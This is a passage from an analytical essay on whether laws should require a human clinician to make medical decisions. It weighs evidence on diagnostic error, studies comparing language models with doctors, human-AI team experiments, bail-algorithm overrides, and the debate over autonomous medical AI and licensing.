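The journal that published the estimate also ran an editorial on its weaknesses. *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?* (Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber, 2023) traced the harm rates for all the diseases to a single figure, the 30.8% of diagnostic errors that end in death or permanent disability. That figure comes from five studies with 374 serious harms among 1,216 errors. Two of the studies asked doctors to recall errors, and people tend to remember the serious ones. Two others reviewed records that had been flagged for signs of trouble, which also raises the rate. The fifth relied on voluntary incident reports and probably understated the rate.

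None of this shows what would have happened to the same patients with a correct diagnosis, so the editorial recommends saying that errors contributed to these harms, not that they caused them. It describes the lower estimate, about half a million people, as probably closer to the truth and still a very large problem.

A 2022 report on emergency departments, which Newman-Toker led for the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), set off a related, angrier dispute. The American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) and other medical societies objected in the *Multi-organizational letter regarding AHRQ report on diagnostic errors* (2022), warning that patients come to greater harm when fear keeps them away from emergency care. Robert Glatter, an emergency physician, complained in MDedge's *Emergency physicians take issue with AHRQ errors report* that the report's headline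 figure of 250,000 deaths a year was extrapolated from a single death in a Canadian emergency department. Hardeep Singh, who studies diagnostic error and considers it a serious problem, said in ACEP Now's *Report on ED Diagnostic Errors Sparks Controversy* that estimates from flawed data make the public trust researchers less.

These objections only partly apply to the estimate of 795,000. Newman-Toker's team took the miss rates for five diseases from the 2022 review, but used its overall harm figures only to check their result. If Glatter is right, that check is less reliable. The validity of the main calculation depends on the five studies behind the 30.8% figure.

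Other methods give very different numbers. BMJ Group's *Most preventable, underscoring need for new approaches to surveillance, say researchers* (2024) reports on a review of records at one hospital center, which estimated that 1 in 14 general medical inpatients suffered a harmful diagnostic error, usually a preventable one. In English primary care, Cheraghi-Sohi's team cite a rate of 35.6 cases of avoidable significant harm per 100,000 patients a year, about 60% of them due to diagnostic error. That is roughly 21 per 100,000, compared with about 250 per 100,000 for the estimate of 795,000 Americans. Most of the gap is probably because the English figure covers only family doctors and only harm that reviewers judged avoidable, while the American one also covers hospitals and counts harm whether or not it was avoidable.

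Even at the low end, doctors' errors do enough harm to satisfy the first premise of the argument against requiring human decision-makers. But the total, like the total of road deaths, is an upper limit on how much of this harm machines could prevent, because it includes people whom a correct diagnosis would not have saved. Newman-Toker and colleagues say the preventable share is uncertain. The total also leaves out the harm from treating people for diseases they don't have, a mistake that machines could make more or less common.

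### A machine and two doctors read the same charts

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested the second premise, that a machine would do better, on records of real patients. Their study in *Science*, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, compared doctors with o1, a language model that OpenAI released in December 2024, on 76 emergency cases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

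*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, a preprint by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), compares a model's diagnoses with those of two specialists in internal medicine. The researchers randomly selected patients whom the hospital had admitted from the emergency room to a general medical ward or intensive care during a two-week period. They copied each patient's written record at triage, when a nurse decides how urgent the case is, then after the emergency doctor's evaluation, and again on admission. The model and the specialists read the same text and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other doctors, who had worked out the final diagnosis from the whole chart, scored the lists without being told who had written them, and could seldom tell.

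Each percentage below is the share of lists that contained the correct diagnosis or one very close to it. The case counts are derived from these percentages.

| Stage | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% (51 cases) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| Emergency doctor's evaluation | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

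*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, gives the triage results as 67.1% for AI and 55.3% for humans, but 55.3% is the better doctor's score. The model beat that doctor by nine cases at triage and by two at admission. The differences were statistically significant only at the first two stages. The model's advantage was therefore largest when the least information was available, which is also when a quick diagnosis can do the most good.

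The model did not make any decisions about these patients' treatment or advise anyone who did. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, because emergency doctors must often decide how urgently to treat someone and whether to admit them before anyone knows the exact diagnosis.

The choice of patients is a bigger problem for estimating lives saved. The sample included only patients who had been admitted, so it left out those with a dangerous disease whom a doctor had wrongly sent home. A better diagnosis might have helped them most. The sample also left out people with nothing seriously wrong, so the study can't show how often the model would raise a false alarm. In addition, the study compared the model with only two doctors, both internists rather than emergency physicians.

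In the same paper, the model did well on written teaching cases, though less uniformly than headlines suggested. Its median score on five cases about how to manage a patient was 89%, against 34% for doctors in an earlier study who used ordinary reference sources. The blogger allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that this 55-point gap cannot be cleanly attributed to the model's superiority. The model was not significantly better than doctors on "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous ones that a doctor has to consider early. The published version dropped the word "superhuman" from the preprint's title.

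OpenAI has since replaced o1 with stronger models, and Brodeur and colleagues expect those to do at least as well. But a higher score on the same test would not fix the gaps in the sample.

### Tests in which the machine has to ask

Reading a finished chart is easier than deciding what to ask the patient and which tests to order. Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested the harder task in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), using 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case began with a short description, and the doctor or software had to request any further information. Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator is software that has a language model play a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, challenge them and choose tests. In its most accurate setting, it solved 85.5% of the cases. Twenty-one experienced doctors from the United States and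 Britain averaged 20%.

The doctors were generalists diagnosing cases that would normally go to specialists, without the colleagues, textbooks or search engines they could consult in practice. Their 20% score is a fair measure of what a generalist can do from memory, but a poor estimate of how often patients with these diseases would go undiagnosed. The cases also included no healthy patients, so the test would not have penalized the machine for a tendency to overdiagnose rare diseases.

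Other comparisons give smaller gaps. The *Nature Medicine* comment lists eight, and the machine scored higher in all of them. In one, by Tu and colleagues (2025), actors played patients in 159 scenarios and typed their answers to either a Google model or one of 20 primary care doctors. The model's first diagnosis was right in 78% of cases and the doctors' in 66%, though the doctors were not used to working by text chat. In another, Ferber and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI models access to simulated hospital records and let them order tests. On 311 cases the AI system reached the right diagnosis 87.8% of the time, against 78.1% for ten doctors. It requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, and the doctors 38.3%.

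Eight results in the same direction make it unlikely that the machine's advantage on such tests is due to chance. But most of the tests share the weakness of using cases that someone has already turned into a clear story. The answers from Ferber's simulated patients, for instance, came from discharge summaries, which doctors write after they have worked out what was wrong.

Machines also make harmful mistakes. The same comment describes a test called NOHARM, in which researchers gave 31 language models 100 real requests for specialist advice. The models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. Scores on other medical tests only moderately predicted a model's safety on NOHARM, so a hospital could choose the model with the best diagnostic score and still get dangerous advice.

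### Trials with real patients

Evidence from real care is scarcer, and in the main trials people kept the final decision. The largest of these trials, MASAI, studied breast screening in more than 105,000 women in Sweden. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk and marked the images to guide the radiologists. One radiologist then read the lower-risk images, and two read the highest-risk ones. A radiologist still decided whether to call a woman back.

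Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's main result in *The Lancet*. They counted interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening and before the next one. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women and the standard group had 1.76. The trial was designed to show that screening with AI was no worse, and it did. The 12% difference could easily be due to chance. Radiologists also had 44% fewer readings to do in the AI group, which matters in countries with too few radiologists. It is not yet known whether fewer women will die as a result.

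In the second trial, Korom and colleagues (2025), a team from the clinic company Penda Health and from OpenAI, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Some clinicians had a tool that checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes, though they could ignore the warnings. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. In the group with the tool, 3.8% of patients said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. OpenAI made the underlying model, so it had an interest in the result.

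A law requiring a clinician to make every diagnosis would have permitted the Kenyan tool. It would also have permitted the Swedish method, unless it required two readers for every image. These trials are therefore good evidence for using AI in medicine, but much weaker evidence that people die because a human makes the final decision.

### From a correct diagnosis to a life saved

An autonomous machine would have to gather the facts itself. In Boston, the text that o1 read at triage already contained a nurse's notes and presumptive diagnosis, and by the time of admission it included the doctors' own assessments. Someone had already questioned a patient who might have been confused or in pain, and decided what to record. In a commentary accompanying the paper by Brodeur and colleagues, Hopkins and Cornelisse remarked that "passing examinations is not the same as being a doctor". Brodeur and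 colleagues acknowledge that they tested text alone, whereas doctors also use what they see and hear, such as how distressed a patient is.

The disease also has to be one that doctors can treat, and treat better if they find it sooner. Newman-Toker and colleagues cite research in which patients whose ischemic stroke (caused by a blocked artery) was correctly diagnosed at first had about a fifth of the death or disability seen in patients whose stroke was missed. For a ruptured abdominal aortic aneurysm, the benefit was about twofold. Early diagnosis of an incurable disease may spare the patient months of tests and worry without prolonging life. A score that gives one point for each correct diagnosis doesn't reflect these differences.

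Machines can also overdiagnose, which means detecting a real disease that would never have troubled the patient, who is then treated unnecessarily. The Swedish trial shows how hard this is to rule out. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group, 76 more than the 262 found in the standard group, which was almost the same size. Yet the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93. Some of the other 65 cancers would probably have surfaced years later, and finding them early may save lives, but others might never have caused symptoms. Two years of follow-up is too short to distinguish between them.

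The human benchmark changes if no doctor is available. For someone who can't afford a doctor, or lives a day's journey from one, the alternative to a machine is no diagnosis at all. If going undiagnosed causes harm at a rate u, the difference h − m in the cost formula becomes u − m, and a machine somewhat worse than a good doctor could still save lives. Newman-Toker and colleagues note that many poorer countries have very limited access to basic diagnostic tests. A rule that reserves diagnosis for doctors may therefore do more harm there than in Boston, provided that patients can get the tests and treatment the machine recommends.

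### A worked example with missed strokes

Stroke is a good disease for turning accuracy into harm avoided, because it is common, often missed and sometimes treatable. Suppose that a machine took over the diagnosis of every possible stroke in American hospitals. The benefit would be:

harm avoided = serious harms after missed strokes × proportion of misses the machine would prevent × proportion of the harm that a correct diagnosis would avert

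For the second term, the example assumes that the machine would prevent the same proportion of missed strokes as it did of missed diagnoses in the Boston study. The gap in percentage points between the doctors and the machine can't be applied directly to strokes, because even the better doctor failed to name the disease in 45% of cases at triage, while doctors miss 17.5% of strokes in practice. The triage rate is so much higher because a list based on a nurse's notes is only a first guess. Against the better doctor at admission, the machine prevented 2 of 16 misses, or 12.5%. Against the other doctor at triage, it prevented 13 of 38, or 34%.

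| Assumption | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harms after missed strokes | 66,000 | 94,000 |
| Misses prevented | 12.5% | 34% |
| Harm averted by a correct diagnosis | 25% | 80% |
| Serious harms avoided per year | about 2,100 | about 26,000 |

The 66,000 is the stroke figure from Newman-Toker and colleagues, reduced by 30% because their total fell by that much when they counted only main diagnoses. The 80% is based on the fivefold difference in outcomes after ischemic stroke, on the assumption that correct diagnosis caused all of it. The 25% is invented, to allow for the possibility that many of these patients were sicker or reached the hospital too late.

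False alarms reduce the benefit. Suppose, again for illustration, that 5 million people a year come to hospitals with dizziness, headache or similar symptoms but have not had a stroke. If the machine wrongly diagnosed a stroke in 5% more of them than doctors do, and 1% of those extra patients suffered serious harm from needless treatment, it would cause 2,500 serious harms. In the high case, more than 23,000 people would still be better off on balance. In the low case, the machine would cause about 400 more serious harms than it prevented.

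The two cases differ mostly because of their last two assumptions, about how many misses the machine would prevent in real hospitals and how much a correct diagnosis helps. More written tests would do little to settle either. A randomized trial that followed emergency patients for several months could measure both, along with the false alarms. Brodeur and colleagues also call for trials in real care.

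These totals are for a machine that diagnoses everyone. If lifting a requirement for human decision-makers shifted only a tenth of diagnoses to machines (s = 0.1), the effect would range from about 40 more serious harms a year to about 2,300 fewer. If doctors who saw the machine's answer made the same diagnoses it would have made alone, a rule that left the decision to them would cause none of these deaths.

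## Whether a human check on the machine keeps the benefit

The usual compromise between human and machine decisions is to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person reviews or approves the machine's output before it takes effect. This seems to keep the machine's accuracy and add a safeguard, but the argument's third premise is that giving people a smaller role would not recover the lives lost by keeping them in charge. Whether that is true depends on how reviewers respond to the machine's answer.

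A reviewer can fail through algorithm aversion, the tendency to override correct outputs even when the machine is known to be more accurate, or through automation bias, the tendency to approve wrong ones. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist under pressure both to accept and to reject an AI tool's output. The specialist examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and thinks it is a harmless cyst, but the tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the warning could lead to needless treatment, while rejecting it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and risking a lawsuit if the tool was right.

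Some doctors give machines too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarizes a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a randomized study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. By one common measure, the AI model was more accurate than 78% of them. Yet seeing its output did not improve the radiologists' average performance, because they relied on it too little. The legal scholar Nicholson Price worries that doctors will rely on AI too much. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he expects this tendency, called automation bias, to persist in high-pressure situations even after medical schools teach more about AI, and he thinks rushed clinics leave doctors little time for careful checking.

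When the machine is good, mistaken overrides do more damage than automation bias because they directly reduce the gain from using it. A reviewer who approves everything gets the machine's own results, so automation bias cannot make the pair less accurate than the machine alone. It does waste the reviewer's time and remove the safeguard. Losing the safeguard is dangerous mainly when the machine is worse than the person, or when a regulator has approved a mediocre machine on the assumption that someone would catch its mistakes.

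### How a reviewer changes the error rate

Suppose that a machine is right in a share p of cases. A reviewer overrides a share f of its right answers and corrects a share c of its wrong ones. The share of cases that end with the right answer is then:

joint accuracy = p × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × c

The check helps only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. If the machine is right with probability p, and the reviewer corrects a wrong answer with probability c and overturns a right one with probability f, then c ÷ f must be greater than p ÷ (1 − p). For a machine that is right 90% of the time, the reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overturn a right one.

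In an invented example, such a machine handles 1,000 cases and gets 900 right. Two reviewers, A and B, would each get 800 right working alone. Reviewer A distrusts the machine and tends to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Reviewer B rarely intervenes but has information about the cases that the machine lacks.

| Who decides | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers corrected | Final accuracy |
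|---|---|---|---|
| Either reviewer alone | – | – | 80% |
| Machine alone | – | – | 90% |
| Machine checked by A | 72 (f = 8%) | 30 (c = 30%) | 85.8% |
| Machine checked by B | 18 (f = 2%) | 40 (c = 40%) | 92.2% |

If j is the rate of harm when a person checks the machine, a rule that requires only human approval adds N × s × (j − m) harm, while a rule that requires people to do the whole job adds N × s × (h − m). With reviewer A, and with every error counted as one unit of harm, the approval rule leads to 42 extra errors per 1,000 cases and a ban on the machine leads to 100, so the check keeps 58% of the gain. With reviewer B, the approval rule leads to 22 fewer errors than the machine alone, so removing the human would do harm.

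Counting every error equally is unrealistic in medicine. If each mistake the reviewer corrects would have done ten times as much harm as each mistaken override, c ÷ f has to exceed only 0.9 instead of 9, and Reviewer A is worth having. A doctor who wastes some money on extra tests but stops the occasional lethal prescription may save lives while lowering the machine's score.

### What experiments with human-AI teams found

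*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, machines and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, on tasks ranging from classifying images to writing text. The paper expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

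On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The second result depended heavily on which of them was more accurate. The combination beat both when people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is also the arrangement that most human-decision requirements specify.

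One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows both patterns with the same type of display and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. People could barely tell real hotel reviews from fake ones, so they had little basis for choosing which of the AI's answers to reject.

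This evidence supports part of the third premise, which as stated is too strong for the average case. When the machine is better, a human check usually loses some of the gain but rarely all of it. The people judging hotel reviews kept 14 of the 18 percentage points the AI could have added. Across all the experiments in which the machine was better, the combination still beat people alone by 0.74.

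The experiments also varied greatly, so the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital or court. Many used online workers with no special training, and most of the AI systems were older kinds, not the language models that doctors now consult.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, addressed that last limitation by pooling 420 papers on generative AI. They found the same pattern, with teams beating people alone by 0.53 and falling short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is much less secure because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI alone. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Teams did better when people and machines handled different parts of the task, though this was a correlation.

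Poor teamwork may partly reflect how researchers set up the experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human-AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Participants typically worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice or feedback on the right answers. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with such feedback. Teams tended to outperform the better of the human or the AI alone when participants got both feedback and explanations of the AI's reasoning (g = 0.3, though the uncertainty range included zero). They did clearly worse than that benchmark when participants got explanations without feedback (g = −0.31).

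That result is hopeful for anyone who wants to keep a human check, but no experiment in the set randomly varied whether people got feedback. The result may also be hard to apply in medicine. An emergency doctor who misses a stroke and sends the patient home may never learn what happened, so hospitals would have to track outcomes and report them to the doctors.

### Clinicians working with a model

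Studies of clinicians show similar results. A 2025 review of 52 studies found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than medical AI alone, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* adds that in this review, by Liu and colleagues, AI generally improved clinicians' performance, and clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 140 studies, most of which reported benefits from humans and AI working together. The two reviews are compatible because a team can outperform doctors working alone without outperforming the AI.

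The design of the check can matter a great deal. In a 2024 experiment by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, doctors who could consult GPT-4 about written cases scored a median of 76%, hardly better than the 74% for doctors without it. The model alone scored 92%. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same cases and scoring to test whether a better procedure would help. They instructed GPT-4 to analyze each case separately from the doctor, then list where the two agreed and disagreed and criticize each proposed diagnosis.

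Seventy doctors took part. Those who saw the model's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who gave their own answers first, using ordinary reference sources, averaged 75% initially and 82% after revising them. The model alone averaged 87%, with a median close to 90%. The difference between the model and the doctors who used it was not statistically significant, but the comparison included only 30 of the model's answers, so it could easily have missed a gap of a few points.

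If the results are taken at face value, the new procedure let doctors keep between 7 and 10 of the 12 points the model could have added, compared with 2 of 18 in the earlier experiment. But the participants also differed, since 32% of the earlier group had never used generative AI, compared with 8% of this one. Still, a law that only required a doctor's approval would have permitted both procedures, even though their results were very different.

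When the doctor answered first, the model apparently followed the doctor, which makes it less useful as a second opinion. In 48% of a sample of these cases, the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses, compared with 3% when the model went first. After consulting the model, doctors improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. The cases were written vignettes, and Everett and colleagues describe the trial as exploratory.

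Telling doctors who is responsible can also change their accuracy. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu gave 96 doctors in China ten written cases and advice from GPT-5.2. Doctors with no special instructions were right in 59% of cases, and doctors told they were fully responsible had almost exactly the same accuracy. Doctors told they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers were right in 50%, a drop that could be due to chance. A fourth group, told that their responsibility depended on how they handled disagreements with the AI, was right in 72%. These figures are rough because each group had only 24 doctors, but they don't support the idea that making doctors fully liable is enough to make them check carefully.

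People and machines can also combine their judgments without either making the final decision alone. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of written cases in which groups of several people and several AI models were the most accurate, because people and models tended to make different mistakes. A hospital could pool independent opinions in the same way. A law that lets one doctor veto the pooled answer would bring back mistaken overrides.

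Rajpurkar proposes a division of labor in which the AI reads the X-rays it is confident about, doctors read the rest, and doctors see the AI's advice only when they are unsure. The Swedish breast-screening trial used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second radiologist. Rajpurkar's proposal goes further, because nobody would review the X-rays the AI is confident about. Doctors would still read some images, but a law that requires a human decision on every image would forbid the arrangement.

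### Judges who override bail algorithms

Outside medicine, the best-known evidence on overrides comes from American bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a defendant goes free before trial. In some courts, an algorithm estimates the risk that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again and recommends a decision, which the judge may reject.

Researchers cannot directly check which overrides were right, because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang estimated these missing outcomes by comparing similar defendants across judges, which was possible because defendants come before stricter or more lenient judges largely by chance. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of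 those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better.

The successful judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking events. They resemble reviewer B, while most of their colleagues resemble reviewer A. A court that abolished overrides would probably gain accuracy on average but lose what its best judges add. It could instead let only judges with a good record of overrides keep that power, but someone would then have to grade judges, which raises questions about judicial independence. The study measures success by defendants' conduct before trial, and a judge may have legitimate reasons for a decision that this measure ignores.

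### The case for autonomous medical AI

In August 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the most prominent attack so far on keeping doctors in the loop. Ezekiel Emanuel, a University of Pennsylvania bioethicist and former White House adviser, wrote it with his research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, the health-technology executive Neal Khosla, and Khosla's father Vinod, a venture capitalist. They argue that AI already equals or outperforms doctors at five mental tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They predict that autonomous AI will be ready for real use in "some, maybe many" kinds of medical work by 2030.

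Much of the evidence offered for the machine's superiority comes from comparisons on written or simulated cases. One exception is a small 2023 trial in patients with type 2 diabetes. When a voice-based AI adjusted their insulin doses, patients reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

Their more distinctive claim is that a supervising doctor will make a superior machine perform worse. They cite the 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, the review of 52 clinical studies, and the GPT-4 experiment in which the model scored 92% and doctors using it scored 76%. They attribute the effect partly to algorithm aversion, which about three quarters of studies on the subject find and which is strongest among experts. They also argue that doctors may lose skill as they come to rely on AI, which researchers have already observed among endoscopists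 who use it during colonoscopies. In the formula for joint accuracy, aversion raises f and loss of skill lowers c.

In Southwick's interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel added that the more accurate the AI is, the more likely a doctor who overrules it is to be wrong. The formula supports this. If a machine is right 99.9% of the time, a reviewer has to be 999 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one just to break even. In 1,000 cases, a doctor who overturned 1% of the right answers would spoil about ten and could correct at most one wrong answer. But no machine in these studies was that accurate, and doctors might overrule such a machine much less often than they do today's.

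A hospital that introduced AI under a doctor's supervision would probably improve on the care it gives now, because in the experiments people with AI did much better than people without it. The same experiments suggest that this care would still be worse than a superior AI could provide alone. Emanuel and his co-authors are making this second comparison when they write that human involvement "will likely worsen patient care", and the quotation is misleading without it.

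They acknowledge other limits. Most of the evidence is simulated, and some recent studies found that doctors matched or outperformed AI, for instance when symptoms were unusual. Language models still behave unpredictably in adversarial tests, and no robot can yet perform most surgery or deliver a baby. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that they also make an exception for radiology, where they think AI has not reliably beaten doctors. Rajpurkar's study seems to weaken the case for that exception.

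According to epocrates, the essay also dismisses an analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, on the grounds that 80 of them tested older versions of ChatGPT. This is a reasonable objection to judging current models by old results. It applies less well to teamwork between doctors and AI, because we can't infer from a model's improvement how doctors will respond to it, and the essay's main evidence on teamwork also dates from 2023 or earlier. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues is more useful here, and its findings agree with that older evidence.

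### Replies from doctors and critics

The American Medical Association released its own framework on the doctor's role the same week. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*) that doctors "have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. Many people would not, but their reluctance doesn't show which option is more likely to save them.

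Whyte made a better point on LinkedIn. According to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, he allowed that Emanuel might be right about the tasks but denied that medicine is "a collection of tasks". This addresses the argument, because a patient with three diseases may need someone to decide which to treat first and what risks are worth taking, and a high score on each separate diagnosis would not settle that. But the reply gives much less support to a rule that the doctor must personally approve every test or prescription than to having a doctor responsible for the patient's care as a whole.

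In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician cites decades of research on health care quality, which found that improving a measurable step in treatment often fails to improve patients' health. This is a problem for the evidence on medical AI, because most studies measure steps, such as whether the AI names the right disease. Ranji gives the example of a randomized trial in Kenyan clinics, where AI improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures.

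Ranji's caution matters because the argument is about deaths and losses, not wrong answers on a test. But the clinicians in his Kenyan example kept the final decision, so the trial shows only that AI with a human in the loop failed to improve the main outcome. Emanuel could reply that he would expect this result. A trial that included AI alone could show whether the AI offers no benefit or the human check removes it, but nobody has run one for most serious conditions. The cardiologist Eric Topol's comment that AI's superiority in real medicine "remains unproven" is therefore fair.

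A commenter on a blog post by the oncologist Vinay Prasad found a more specific flaw in the claim that doctors add nothing. Real records, unlike the tidied cases in most experiments, contain old errors that later notes repeat, and a doctor may notice that the patient does not match the file. An experiment with clean files gives the doctor no such errors to catch, so it sets c too low in the formula and probably underestimates the value of a human check in an ordinary clinic.

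Other critics focused on the authors' financial interests. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a company that offers AI-assisted primary care. Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and was an early investor in OpenAI. Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with health-care holdings. The Medical Republic called the essay's publication an editorial failure and complained that a press release had presented an opinion piece as a peer-reviewed study.

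These interests are a good reason to check whether the essay's evidence was chosen fairly, but they are not evidence that the conclusion is false. The complaint about the press release is justified. The central analysis of 106 experiments comes from researchers at MIT, and its results would be the same if nobody had cited it in *JAMA*. Prasad observed that most essays in the journal come from people who profit from what they recommend, and he considered the essay's main claim plausible. The AMA also has an interest, because it represents a profession whose work is at stake.

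### Laws that require a clinician to decide

California has one of the clearest requirements for a human decision-maker. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from using software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the relevant field, must decide whether treatment is medically necessary and consider the patient's own medical history.

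The ban on software targets decisions that withhold or postpone care, which makes it easier to defend than a rule that treats every decision alike. If a doctor wrongly overrules the software's recommended denial, the insurer pays for unnecessary treatment, but if nobody corrects a wrongful denial, the patient may go without treatment. The second error is probably more harmful, so even a mediocre reviewer could do some good.

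For the check to work, however, the reviewer has to look at the case. In 2023, before the law existed, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a computer system to reject more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. Doctors formally made those decisions, but 1.2 seconds is not long enough to read a medical record. If a law requires a doctor's signature but not time for review, the error rate may be the same as if the software had decided alone.

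Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, made this criticism of government oversight rules generally in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. In his view, the policies also make faulty algorithms look acceptable, and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the employee who approved the output. Toro-Tobon makes a similar complaint about medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs. This in effect makes busy clinicians answerable for systems they did not build.

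Green and Emanuel agree that human checks often fail. Emanuel wants to remove the check where the machine is better, while Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit both to democratic review before using the algorithm. Which approach is better depends on the machine. If it does less harm than people would in the same conditions, dropping a useless check saves time and loses nothing. But a useless check on an untested machine hides the danger, so it is safer not to use the machine until someone has tested it.

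### Prescribing and licensing without a doctor

Utah has begun to test the alternative. In January 2026 the state announced an arrangement with Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions for patients who already take a drug. The announced terms covered about 190 common medicines and excluded controlled substances. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the software could renew prescriptions on its own. Doctronic also offers what STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* describes as an "AI doctor", which discusses symptoms, suggests diagnoses and sometimes refers people to human physicians by video.

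Prescription renewals are a sensible place to start using AI because a person has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. For the same reason, they are weak evidence about whether AI could safely do those two tasks itself. The main risks in a renewal are that the patient's condition has changed or that a new drug interacts with the old one, and the software's questions have to be good enough to detect either.

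National rules are less settled. In August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper that considered evaluating medical devices based on generative AI somewhat as regulators evaluate physicians. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Emanuel have proposed going further and licensing autonomous clinical AI, according to Axios' *Future of Health Care*. Wachter supports licensing even though the *JAMA* essay singles him out for arguing that doctors aided by AI will provide the best care and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". This suggests that people can agree on licensing autonomous AI while disagreeing about which kind of care is better.

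A license would not settle who pays for a machine's mistakes or how insurers should pay for care that no clinician provided. Emanuel told Southwick that these gaps also delay research, because hospitals are reluctant to test autonomous AI on real patients without rules on liability and payment. Regulators therefore lack the evidence they need to permit autonomous care, and researchers can't gather that evidence without permission.

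A limited trial such as Utah's can break that circle if its review period is long enough. Suppose doctors check 250 renewals of one class of drug and find no serious error. The true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2% (3 ÷ 250, a standard approximation for the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, 100,000 renewals would include about 1,200 serious errors. Checking 3,000 renewals without finding a serious error would lower the limit to 0.1%. If independent experts then judged each disagreement between the doctors and the software, the state would also learn how often the doctors were wrong.

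## Slow and mistaken decisions by officials

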